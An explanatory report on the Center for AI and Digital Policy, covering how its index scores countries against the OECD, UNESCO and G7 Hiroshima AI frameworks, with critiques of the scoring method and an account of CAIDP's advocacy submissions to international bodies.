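# The Center for AI and Digital Policy and the OECD, UNESCO and G7 frameworks for AI

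## What are the three frameworks, and what is CAIDP?

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Washington, DC. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy lawyer, founded it in 2020 and runs it with Merve Hickok, its president. Much of its work is pressing governments to keep commitments they have already made. Between 2019 and 2023, governments made three broad international agreements on artificial intelligence: the OECD AI Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. CAIDP publishes a yearly index that scores countries partly on whether they have formally endorsed such agreements and implemented them in law and practice.

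All three agreements are soft law, meaning international commitments that are not legally binding. The Framework Convention on AI, by contrast, is a treaty that binds the states that become parties to it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation based in Strasbourg, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly calls it the first treaty of its kind.

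### The OECD AI Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compare and coordinate their economic policies. On 22 May 2019, its ministers adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first AI standard agreed between governments. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society had worked out its scope in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and officials then turned their work into a draft.

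Half of the text consists of five principles, which the OECD wants both governments and "AI actors" (anyone who builds, deploys or operates AI systems) to promote and put into effect:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- Respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. Fairness and privacy come under this heading.
- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should get enough information to challenge the result.
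- Robustness, security and safety, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.
- Accountability, which includes keeping data and decisions traceable and managing risk at every phase of a system's life.

The other half makes five recommendations to governments alone: to invest in AI research and development; to foster an inclusive "ecosystem" of data, computing power and shared knowledge; to shape a policy environment that supports trustworthy AI and works across borders; to build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market; and to cooperate internationally. The wording is mild. Governments "should consider" public investment and should review their regulations "as appropriate". None of the recommendations obliges a government to pass a particular law or ban a particular use of AI, so a government can easily claim that it complies, and the claim is hard to check.

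The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment and expects that the countries adhering to it "will do their best to implement" it. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere. In June 2019, at their summit in Osaka, G20 leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. This brought the principles to China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members.

The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, mainly to make clear that it covers generative AI. An AI system is now defined as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition may be the most consequential passage in the document. In a report to its ministers, the OECD (2024) noted that the EU had adopted the updated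 definition in its AI Act and the Council of Europe had adopted it in its convention. The definition thus moved from a non-binding text into binding law, though it imposes no duties itself.

In the broader revision of May 2024, ministers added language on misinformation, intentional and unintentional misuse, environmental sustainability and making different countries' rules work together. They also expanded the safety principle so that it calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely take out of service a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

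The number of countries adhering to the OECD principles has grown slowly. It was 42 in May 2019, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), and 46 by December 2023: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD's overview of the principles gives 47 adherents, which fits those 46 countries plus the European Union. That figure is probably a little out of date, because Saudi Arabia has since joined. Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* lists it among ten non-member states, which would make 48 countries, or 49 adherents with the EU.

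The OECD's digital policy committee must periodically report to the Council on whether adherents are implementing the Recommendation. In its 2024 report, the OECD concluded that they were, and counted about 850 policy initiatives and 41 national AI strategies among them. But those numbers come mainly from a twice-yearly survey in which each government's own contact point describes that government's policies. Such a count is decent evidence that governments are active, but much weaker evidence that their activity protects anyone. The next report is due within five years of the 2024 revision, and after that the committee need report only once a decade.

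### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) on 23 November 2021, when UNESCO had 193 member states. The United States had left in 2018 and was not among them. The Conference adopted the text for the whole membership, whereas at the OECD states sign up one by one. Nearly every government in the world can therefore be counted as a supporter, so support reveals very little about any one of them.

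The UNESCO document is far longer and broader than the OECD's. It has four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including data, gender, the environment, education, labour and health. It gives no single definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology. Instead, it covers systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", at every stage from research to disassembly and termination.

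Member states apply all this "on a voluntary basis", but much of it is specific enough for an outsider to check. Governments should set up a procedure for ethical impact assessments, particularly for public authorities. Authorities should prohibit the use of any system they find would violate the state's human-rights obligations. States should not give AI systems legal personality. Users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine imitating one, and to ask for a human instead.

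The best-known provision is in paragraph 26: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring generally means rating people on their behaviour across many parts of life and treating them better or worse as a result. The OECD text has no equivalent sentence. But the paragraph defines neither term, so a government with a large camera network can claim that its surveillance is targeted.

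UNESCO calls on member states to monitor and evaluate their own AI ethics policies "credibly and transparently". It offers help, including the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a questionnaire-based review of how ready a country is to apply the recommendation. It also suggests bodies that states "may wish to consider", such as an ethics commission or an AI observatory. The monitoring chapter contains no deadlines. But when the recommendation was adopted, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said the organisation would ask states to report regularly on their progress, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

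### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. On 30 October 2023 the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed two documents that had come out of it. One is a set of eleven guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI. The other, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, builds on the principles and turns them into eleven actions, with detail under each. Put briefly, developers should:

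1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using independent outside testers as well as their own.
2. Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish reports on what their systems can do, where they fall short and what they are fit for.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
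5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in security, including protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
7. Use watermarks or similar techniques, where feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research and investment that reduce risks to safety, security and society.
9. Give priority to systems that address major problems such as climate change, health and education.
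10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of their data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 wrote this code for companies and other developers, not for states. It is the only one of the three agreements that deals at any length with the most capable models. Under the first action, developers commit to paying attention, "as appropriate", to whether a system could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself or train other models. In a passage before the list of actions, the G7 says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. However, none of the eleven actions commits developers to shutting a system down.

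The G7 governments presented the code as something for developers to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and they promised to work on ways of monitoring it. Support has since spread beyond the G7. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page of documents and dates on the initiative, lists 66 countries and regions in a Friends Group that Japan set up, as of March 2026, and 25 organisations that had published reports through an OECD-run scheme by May 2026. It is hard to hold governments in the Friends Group to the agreement because the code describes the conduct of companies, many of them in other countries.

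### CAIDP

Rotenberg started CAIDP at the Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank in Boston. He had previously led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group that campaigns on privacy and civil liberties, and CAIDP's methods partly reflect that background. CAIDP responds to official consultations, files complaints with regulators and publishes the results. It is now a separate charity, incorporated in Washington, and has had US tax-exempt status since December 2021. Rotenberg is its executive director, and Hickok is its president and policy director. They sign many of its statements to governments.

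CAIDP is a small organisation. It lists 14 staff, including the director and five teaching fellows of its AI Policy Clinic, which runs courses in AI policy. It can cover many countries in its index because volunteers in its research groups help gather the material on national policies. The donors it names are individuals and foundations, including the Omidyar Network, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

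CAIDP states three goals. The first is to monitor how governments implement the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD AI Principles, together with the G20 version of those principles. The second is to support new legal frameworks, naming the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention. The third is to promote the Universal Guidelines for AI. The Hiroshima AI Process, which CAIDP became involved in later, is not among these goals. In October 2025, Japan's communications ministry announced that CAIDP had joined a group of organisations that support the process.

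### The Universal Guidelines and the termination obligation

The Universal Guidelines are older than CAIDP and all three agreements. The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition that EPIC organised, released them in Brussels on 23 October 2018, to coincide with an international conference of data-protection commissioners. According to EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018), more than 150 experts and 40 organisations had endorsed them by then, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The OECD's expert group was still at work, and CSISAC, the council that represents civil-society groups at the OECD, told its members in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that it would propose the Guidelines as a reference for OECD policy.

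The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has twelve short items. Two give individuals the right to know the basis of an AI decision about them and the right to have a person make the final decision. Eight place obligations on the institutions that run AI systems, in areas such as fairness, accuracy, data quality, public safety and cybersecurity. The remaining two prohibit secret profiling and "unitary scoring", meaning a general-purpose score that a national government gives its citizens or residents.

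The ban on unitary scoring resembles UNESCO's later provision on social scoring but is narrower because it applies only to national governments. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) justifies this limit on the grounds that competition and regulation might restrain a private company's score, but nothing would counterbalance a score from the state.

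The twelfth item is the termination obligation, which CAIDP has since put before several international bodies. It requires an institution that has set up an AI system to terminate it "if human control of the system is no longer possible". The Public Voice explains the obligation in three sentences of the explanatory memorandum, calling it "the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system". The memorandum does not define control or specify who decides that it has been lost.

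The trigger for the duty changed during drafting. In a version that the Michael Dukakis Institute posted before the launch, the duty applied if the institution "will lose control of the system". In the final wording, it applies after control is lost, when the institution may also be unable to switch the system off. The sensible reading is that the duty also applies before control is lost, and that nobody should run a system without a reliable means of stopping it.

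On that reading, it comes close to the safety language that OECD ministers adopted in 2024. But the OECD calls for mechanisms that let people take a harmful system out of service "as needed", and leaves that decision to whoever runs the system, whereas the Universal Guidelines require the institution to shut the system down once human control is lost.

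## How does CAIDP measure whether countries keep their commitments?

A government can easily sign up to the OECD AI Principles, and it can then usually point to a strategy or a task force as proof that it complies. CAIDP tries to check such claims with the CAIDP Index, an annual report that describes each country's AI policies. CAIDP's researchers answer the same twelve questions about every country and rank the countries by their scores. They score endorsement (a government's formal statement that it supports a framework) separately from implementation (what the government then does in law, institutions and practice).

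The first edition, *The AI Social Contract Index 2020* (2020), lists CAIDP's answers for every country and explains how CAIDP graded each question, so readers can recalculate the totals.

### How a country gets its score

CAIDP began with the 25 largest economies and added a few countries it considered "high-impact", for a total of 30. For each country, its researchers searched online for government documents, news coverage and reports from independent groups, and wrote a narrative chapter. They preferred sources in English and sometimes used machine translation for the rest.

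The chapter on the United States shows the kind of evidence the researchers used. It covers executive orders on AI, city bans on facial recognition, a new California privacy law and the lack of a federal privacy agency. On public participation, the researchers noted that federal agencies had asked for comments on AI rules. They also noted that the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, tried to keep its deliberations secret until it lost a court case brought by EPIC, Rotenberg's former organisation. The United States got a "partly" on that question.

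CAIDP gives one point for a "yes", half a point for a "partly" and nothing for a "no" or an "unclear", though it may raise an "unclear" later if evidence turns up. All twelve questions carry equal weight, so the top score is 12. CAIDP then sorts the countries into five tiers. In 2020 it set the boundaries to put Tier III in the middle of the distribution, so a country's tier depended partly on how the others scored.

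Here are the 2020 questions, with the points that Taiwan and China received:

| Question in 2020 | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the country endorsed the OECD/G20 AI Principles? | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Is it implementing the OECD AI Principles? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. Has it endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Is it implementing the Universal Declaration? | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5. Can the public participate meaningfully in making AI policy? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
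| 6. Are AI policy documents readily available? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7. Is there independent oversight of AI? | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8. Does national AI policy include goals such as fairness and accountability? | 1 | 1 |
| 9. Is there a legal right to algorithmic transparency? | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Has the country supported the Universal Guidelines for AI? | 0 | 0 |
| 11. Has it supported the Social Contract for the Age of AI? | 0.5 | 0 |
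| 12. Did its data-protection agency sponsor two international resolutions on AI? | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5.5** | **5.0** |

Algorithmic transparency here means a person's right to see the logic, factors and data behind a decision about them. The Social Contract is a set of aspirational goals that members of the Boston Global Forum, a think tank, endorsed.

Taiwan belongs to neither the OECD nor the G20, so it lost a full point on the first question. China got that point because G20 leaders had welcomed a version of the principles in 2019. But Taiwan scored half a point more than China on each of human rights, oversight and the Social Contract, so it finished just ahead even though only China had endorsed the principles. Both countries were in Tier IV.

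However, the question on implementing the OECD AI Principles contributed nothing to this result. CAIDP gave a "partly" to 29 of the 30 countries and a "no" to Kazakhstan. Rwanda and Thailand, which had not endorsed the principles, got the same half point as Germany. CAIDP conceded that progress of this kind is hard to assess empirically, and that there was "far more information about what governments intend to do than what they have done". This was a fair point in 2020, but the first edition therefore gave little indication of which countries were carrying out the principles. The third question also did little to separate countries, since every country except Saudi Arabia got full marks for endorsing the Universal Declaration.

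Equal weighting also has some odd effects. Mexico scored nothing for public participation or for publishing its policy documents, but it earned a full point because its data-protection agency had sponsored two resolutions at the Global Privacy Assembly, an international conference of privacy regulators. Setting up an independent body to oversee AI would also earn a country at most one point.

*The AI Social Contract Index 2020* also contains mistakes. Russia's twelve answers add up to 6.0, but CAIDP printed 5.0 and put Russia in Tier IV. With 6.0, it would have tied with Israel and Singapore in Tier III. Italy's answers add up to 9.5, but its printed score is 9.0. Poland and Turkey each have one score in the grid and another in the ranking. None of this suggests bad faith, but many countries are half a point apart, so small mistakes can change the ranking.

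### What has changed since 2020

The index covered 50 countries in its second edition, 75 in its third, 80 in its fourth and fifth, and 90 in 2026. CAIDP used to name each edition after the year it covered but now names it after the year of publication, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), the web page for the fifth edition. As a result, no edition covering 2024 has that year in its name.

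The questions have changed less than the list of countries. In the report on 2022, CAIDP added a question about implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation. It graded that question in more detail in the report on 2023, according to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2024). It has also updated the twelfth question to reflect privacy regulators' new resolutions on facial recognition in 2022 and generative AI in 2023.

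By 2025, questions 10 and 11 covered the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the UNESCO Recommendation, according to *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, a review by Puerta Pereira (2025) for the Portulans Institute, a research organisation. This was a clear improvement, because outsiders can at least check whether a state has signed a treaty. In 2020 the two questions had covered the Universal Guidelines and the Social Contract, which governments had no formal way to endorse, so CAIDP could not give any country full marks on them. No country got full marks for OECD implementation either, so the highest score available in practice was 10.5, which Germany received. CAIDP also had ties to the texts on which it was grading governments. EPIC had organised the coalition behind the Universal Guidelines, and CAIDP had timed the first edition for a Boston Global Forum event.

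Four of the twelve questions in the 2025 list cover whether a country has endorsed the OECD AI Principles, the Universal Declaration, the treaty and the privacy regulators' resolutions. Three cover implementation, and the other five cover how a country makes, words and oversees its AI policy. UNESCO appears only under implementation, which makes sense because nearly every government supports its text. One of the other five questions can be satisfied just by including the right goals in the national AI policy. A government could therefore earn five of the twelve points through endorsements and wording, without changing how anyone uses AI.

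*Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) describes countries as making progress on implementation by completing UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology. Yoder edits the index and Randolph is CAIDP's associate director, so this is presumably close to how CAIDP thinks about grading the UNESCO question. But the assessment covers only readiness, and a government can complete it and then do nothing.

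None of CAIDP's questions covers the Hiroshima AI Process. It is absent from Puerta Pereira's list for 2025 and from the 2026 list that Rotenberg showed in a talk in Toronto in May, *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg 2026). (The 2026 list includes public participation twice, as numbers 5 and 8. The second is almost certainly a slip for the question about goals in national policy, since the other eleven questions match the 2025 list.) CAIDP's recommendations for 2025 do call for governments to implement and enforce the process. The questions probably omit it because the Hiroshima code addresses companies, and CAIDP said in 2020 that it was evaluating only governments. Rotenberg mentions the process among the strengths of Japan and Canada, so it may influence how researchers see a country, but countries receive no points for it.

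### The 2026 ratings

CAIDP launched the sixth edition in Washington on 9 April 2026. By then almost 1,500 people had contributed to it. In his Toronto slides, Rotenberg places six countries in Tier I: Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. France and Germany are in Tier II with other European democracies. The United States is in Tier III with many Latin American and African countries, and China, India and Russia are in Tier IV. South Korea, one of the leaders in 2025, is not in Tier I, even though Rotenberg counts its new AI law among the year's advances.

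He describes the American position as a significant downgrade, and blames the Trump administration for withdrawing from international commitments and revoking President Biden's executive order on AI. But the United States was also in Tier III in 2020, the index's first year, with 7.5 points.

*States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, an article by Whitford (2026) for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the United States ranked near the middle of the index and that state laws may have kept it from ranking lower. If so, the score partly reflects legislatures that are resisting the federal approach, which is hard to square with Rotenberg's description of the index as relying on "objective, verifiable actions by national governments". Past endorsements probably help the US score too. The United States backed the OECD AI Principles in 2019 and signed the Council of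 Europe treaty in 2024, and the index's questions cover whether a country has endorsed these texts, not whether its current government still cares about them.

Rotenberg's slides are inconsistent about Canada. The country's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that would have regulated AI systems according to their risk, failed to pass Parliament. He acknowledges this on one slide and explains that Canada's place in Tier I reflects "existing strengths rather than comprehensive AI-specific legislation". But on another slide he lists the same bill as a strength and describes it as "in progress".

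Canada's Tier I rating is easier to defend than the slides. The index has no question about whether a country has passed a general AI law, and the OECD AI Principles do not require one. Canada has a privacy law, a privacy commissioner who has investigated Clearview AI and OpenAI, and a directive on automated decisions in government. It has also signed the treaty. All of these are relevant to questions in the index. But the rating does not mean that Canada has binding rules for AI across the economy.

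Rotenberg also told his audience that countries which exclude civil society "cannot achieve Tier I status". No published scoring rule has that effect. Puerta Pereira describes the score in the 2025 edition as the sum of twelve equal parts, so a country that gets zero for public participation loses one point and can still earn the other eleven. Either CAIDP has added a rule or, more likely, Rotenberg meant that such countries tend to lose points elsewhere as well.

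### Which governments have endorsed and implemented the OECD AI Principles?

In 2020, CAIDP gave no country full marks for implementing the OECD AI Principles. It later gave full marks to Canada, France, Japan and Korea. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) says this was because the four countries were "central to the development and implementation" of the framework.

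This is the weakest scoring in the index. Helping to write a set of principles is diplomacy, and it is little evidence of whether people in France can challenge a decision that an algorithm made about them. The word "implementation" in the explanation restates the grade without giving evidence for it. All four countries may well have deserved higher marks than most, but CAIDP would need to show what they had done at home. It rewarded something much closer to endorsement, on a question meant to measure implementation.

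In the same edition, CAIDP tied the grade for implementing the Universal Declaration to the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that classes countries as free, partly free or not free. Anyone can now check that grade, but one of the twelve points now measures political freedom in general, which isn't necessarily connected with AI.

CAIDP also wrote that "over 50" governments had endorsed the OECD/G20 AI Principles, while the OECD counted 46 adherents in December 2023. Both numbers can be right, because CAIDP includes G20 members that accepted the G20 version without adhering to the OECD Recommendation. Six countries were in that position at the time (China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa), bringing the total to 52.

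CAIDP gives a full point both to countries that adhere to the OECD Recommendation and to G20 members that welcomed similar principles in a summit declaration. This is a defensible way to count support for a set of ideas, but only adherents have joined an arrangement under which the OECD's committee must report on how they implement the Recommendation.

### Independent scores and the OECD's own

CAIDP does the scoring itself because it thinks governments should not be the main source of evidence about their own conduct. In 2020 it described the OECD's reporting on implementation as "mostly anecdotal and inconclusive". Its researchers began with that reporting and then turned to news coverage and to organisations not aligned with governments. Pam Dixon, who contributed to the index and worked on the OECD AI Principles as an expert, argued similarly in World Privacy Forum's *WPF commends CAIDP's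 AI and Democratic Values Index* for comparing strategies "on the books" with what happens "on the ground".

The OECD still relies heavily on information from governments. It based its 2023 review of implementation on the initiatives they had reported to its online database. For the review that went to ministers in 2024, it also sent a questionnaire to government delegates. It named Canada as a country that had set up an observatory to evaluate its AI strategy, but called such monitoring and evaluation mechanisms "still rare".

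There is good evidence that this database needs checking. For *Building Trust in AI* (2023), Susan Aaronson, a researcher at George Washington University, examined 814 initiatives from 62 countries. Governments had evaluated at most eight of them, less than one percent. She also found that some of what governments told the OECD did not match what they published on their own websites. According to George Washington University's *Analysis finds most countries are failing to report on and evaluate their AI Initiatives*, in some cases she could find no evidence that the government had done anything, and some links to government sites did not work.

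Aaronson's findings support CAIDP's argument, but they also suggest why its scoring is difficult. CAIDP's researchers work mostly from published material. If governments hardly ever evaluate their AI programmes, the researchers have few results to score and must rely on laws, strategies and institutions. Puerta Pereira describes one way to address this. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, a separate ranking of 138 countries, researchers adjust each country's scores using outside data on how effective its government's measures are. CAIDP makes no such general adjustment.

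CAIDP is independent of the governments it grades, but it has its own stake in the questions it grades them on. It campaigned for the Council of Europe treaty and now awards a point for endorsing it. At the launch of the 2026 edition, it gave an award to Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general (CAIDP, *AI and Democratic Values Roundtable*, 2026). Rotenberg's slides quote Berset calling the index "a trusted global reference". These ties don't make the scores wrong, but they are a reason to look at the answers behind a country's tier before relying on it.

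The OECD (2026) published its own index in February. An expert group met eight times over two years to develop it, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which also supports CAIDP, funded the work. So far the index covers only OECD members. The OECD says it is not meant as a country ranking and does not provide "an absolute measure of implementation". In arguing for the project, the OECD listed a "government-endorsed methodology" among the advantages. CAIDP would presumably consider that a drawback, since the governments being assessed approve the methodology.

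The two indexes also measure different things. The OECD built its five components around its five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research. CAIDP deliberately leaves out investment, patents and publications, and asks mostly about rights, transparency and oversight, which the other half of the OECD text covers. A country that spends heavily on AI research but gives citizens no way to contest automated decisions could therefore do well in the OECD's index and badly in CAIDP's.

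## What has CAIDP sought from the OECD and UNESCO?

CAIDP tries to influence the organisations whose texts it uses to grade governments. It has commented on OECD work on classifying AI systems, on AI risks and on privacy technology, and a senior UNESCO official has called it a partner. Rotenberg had a part in writing the OECD AI Principles while he was president of EPIC, but CAIDP did not, because it was founded the year after ministers adopted them.

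### Rotenberg and the drafting of the OECD AI Principles

The expert group that worked out the scope of the principles was informal, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). Of the 55 members the OECD lists, well over half represented governments or the European Commission, four represented business and two trade unions. Rotenberg had one of the two seats for CSISAC, the civil-society council. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who later joined CAIDP's board, chaired the group.

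Rotenberg addressed the OECD at a meeting in Paris on 19 November 2018, while the group was at work. In *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, Rotenberg (2018) asked for "red lines" that governments should not cross, whatever the promised benefits of AI. He presented the Universal Guidelines and highlighted three of their requirements: a ban on secret profiles, termination of systems that people can no longer control, and a ban on unitary scoring by national governments. He thought the ban on scoring was perhaps the most important. He argued that governments would find scoring systems too easy to adopt, and that the systems would then become harder to assess and control.

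He made another appeal on 11 March 2019. According to EPIC (2019), he urged the OECD to adopt a "bold" framework that would protect fundamental rights. The OECD committee approved the draft at a special meeting three days later.

The text that ministers adopted in May 2019 has none of Rotenberg's red lines. It shares the goals of fairness, transparency and accountability with the Universal Guidelines, but this is weak evidence of his influence, since he had told the Paris meeting that many of the Guidelines were familiar. EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* credits civil-society groups, and EPIC's own Public Voice project, with "a key role" in developing the principles. They certainly took part, but Rotenberg did not get anything he asked for that governments were not already inclined to accept.

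He was still speaking for EPIC in February 2020, when the OECD launched its online AI Policy Observatory. EPIC (2020) reported that he praised the principles and warned about the effects of automated decisions on employment, education and criminal justice. A colleague took over EPIC's place on CSISAC's steering committee that April, according to CSISAC (2019). He therefore worked on the principles for EPIC rather than CAIDP, but that work probably explains why CAIDP had good contacts at the OECD from the start.

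### Classifying AI systems

CAIDP's first listed submission to the OECD concerned a draft framework to help policymakers assess the opportunities and risks of different types of AI system (OECD, 2021). An assessor would answer a set of questions about a particular system. According to a call for comments posted to the mailing list of KICTANet, a Kenyan technology-policy network, the draft grouped these questions under four dimensions: context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output.

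CAIDP sent its comments on 30 June 2021, the last day of the consultation. EPIC, which Rotenberg had left by then, sent separate comments the same day.

EPIC's *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2021) objected to splitting the draft's criteria into core and optional ones. The optional criteria included the people a system affects, whether they can opt out, and the risks to human rights and well-being. EPIC expected busy assessors to skip them. It also doubted the OECD's estimate that an assessment would take 15 to 20 minutes, and noted that many assessors would work for companies that profit from the system. It wanted every question to be compulsory, more questions on bias, and a clear account of what enforcement would require.

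The final version, which OECD (2022) published the following February, has a fifth dimension, "People & Planet", which partly meets EPIC's complaint by giving the effects on people their own heading. But the framework is still voluntary, and nothing in it forces a company to answer honestly.

The OECD thanked 22 commenters for "particularly noteworthy" feedback, including CAIDP (listed with Rotenberg's name), EPIC, Intel, Lenovo and the Canadian government. It wrote that it had made significant revisions but did not match any of them to a commenter, and it received more than 850 comments and survey responses, according to its slides on the framework. CAIDP can fairly claim that the OECD noticed its submission, but this is not enough evidence to credit CAIDP with the new dimension.

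The OECD reported in 2024 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had drawn on the framework for its own AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

### Risk thresholds and privacy technology

CAIDP lists its second submission, dated 1 October 2024, as comments "on AI Risks". That date was the extended deadline for an OECD consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI, so CAIDP was almost certainly responding to that consultation. A risk threshold is a level, such as an amount of computing power used in training, above which a developer must do more to assess or reduce a system's risks.

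On its *AI Futures* consultation page, the OECD asked whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate, what other kinds might be valuable, and what requirements should apply to a system that exceeds one. The question about requirements was an obvious place to propose the termination obligation, which CAIDP recommended to governments the following year.

The consultation led to a research paper. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported on the consultation and on a survey that asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. Three of the six authors worked at the OECD. Participants generally agreed that several kinds of organisation should set thresholds together, and that there should be different types of threshold for different purposes. They were divided on how much weight to give computing power, how to set each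 type and how many there should be. The paper records expert opinion and does not set a standard or commit any government to a threshold or to a duty to shut a system down.

The third submission was a statement of 12 June 2025 for the OECD's expert group on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are techniques for using data without exposing it. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer process data without decrypting it. CAIDP already had some involvement in the subject, as Rotenberg was listed as a participant in a workshop on these technologies and AI that the United Kingdom, Estonia and the OECD held in London in May 2024. OECD (2024) contains the workshop's agenda.

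Five days after CAIDP's statement, the OECD published *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025). The report concludes that these technologies can reduce the need to collect more data and help organisations build AI models together confidentially, but that they "are not silver bullets", because it is hard to keep a system useful, efficient and easy to use at the same time. It suggests that governments encourage the technologies through guidance, research funding and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products. CAIDP's statement probably came too late to affect the report, but the expert group could still use the statement in later work.

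A gap separates the first two submissions. The dated statements on CAIDP's list include none to the OECD about the May 2024 revision of the principles, even though the revision's new safety language is the closest the OECD has come to a termination obligation. The statements CAIDP did send concern the expert work around the principles, where an outside group can be heard more easily and the stakes are lower.

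### The appeals to the G20

CAIDP took an early interest in how the G20 was implementing its version of the principles. CAIDP's *OECD Report Examines Implementation of AI Principles* summarised the first report on the subject, by the G20's Digital Economy Task Force. That report found that G20 countries were moving quickly, though most of their initiatives were very recent. It surveyed "rationales and illustrative actions", so it collected examples more than it tested whether the initiatives worked.

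CAIDP appealed twice to the G20 on AI policy in 2021, sending a statement to the task force on 17 March and another to the G20 on 27 October, three days before the leaders met in Rome. It had good reason to approach the G20 as well as the OECD, because China, India and Russia fall outside the OECD's reporting duty and so face very little pressure to act on the principles unless somebody raises them at the G20. The G20 cannot compel them either, so CAIDP was asking for political attention, which is about all a summit declaration can provide.

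### CAIDP and the UNESCO Recommendation

There is no sign that CAIDP helped shape the UNESCO Recommendation. Its list of dated statements, which starts in February 2021, includes none on the draft. Much of the drafting was over by then. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an expert group had produced a first version by early May 2020, and the draft is dated 7 September 2020. CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes UNESCO's consultations, which included online surveys, regional meetings and a public deliberation run from Montreal with 611 participants. People who later worked with CAIDP may have taken part in these, but a statement from CAIDP itself would have had to come in the last months before the Recommendation was adopted in November 2021.

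Since its report on 2022, CAIDP has pressed countries to begin implementing UNESCO's Recommendation, chiefly by giving them credit for doing so in its index. It also cites the Recommendation in arguments about binding law. When the Dutch data-protection authority asked for views on the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring, CAIDP's European arm argued for a ban without loopholes and cited both UNESCO and the Universal Guidelines in support. Helping advocates argue for a strict reading of binding law may be the most practical use of the Recommendation, which cannot itself stop a Dutch agency from scoring people, as the AI Act can.

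### What does a readiness assessment show?

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) helps a government assess its starting position across five dimensions, which Yoder and Randolph list as legal, socio-cultural, economic, technical and infrastructural. A completed assessment should therefore show, for instance, whether a country has a data-protection law but few people with the skills to enforce it, or whether much of the population lacks reliable internet access.

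This information is useful, particularly for a government that has never collected it in one place. But it describes a country's condition at one moment and cannot show whether the government later fixed the problems, or whether a particular system treats people fairly.

By May 2025, Yoder and Randolph could name 15 countries that had completed the RAM:

- Brazil, Chile, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and Uruguay
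- Gabon, Kenya, Mozambique, Senegal and South Africa
- Morocco and Saudi Arabia
- Indonesia
- The Netherlands

This list is CAIDP's and not an official UNESCO count. The Netherlands is the only EU member on it and the only one of the five countries at the top of CAIDP's 2025 ranking. The other four are Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, so a country evidently doesn't need the assessment to do well in the index.

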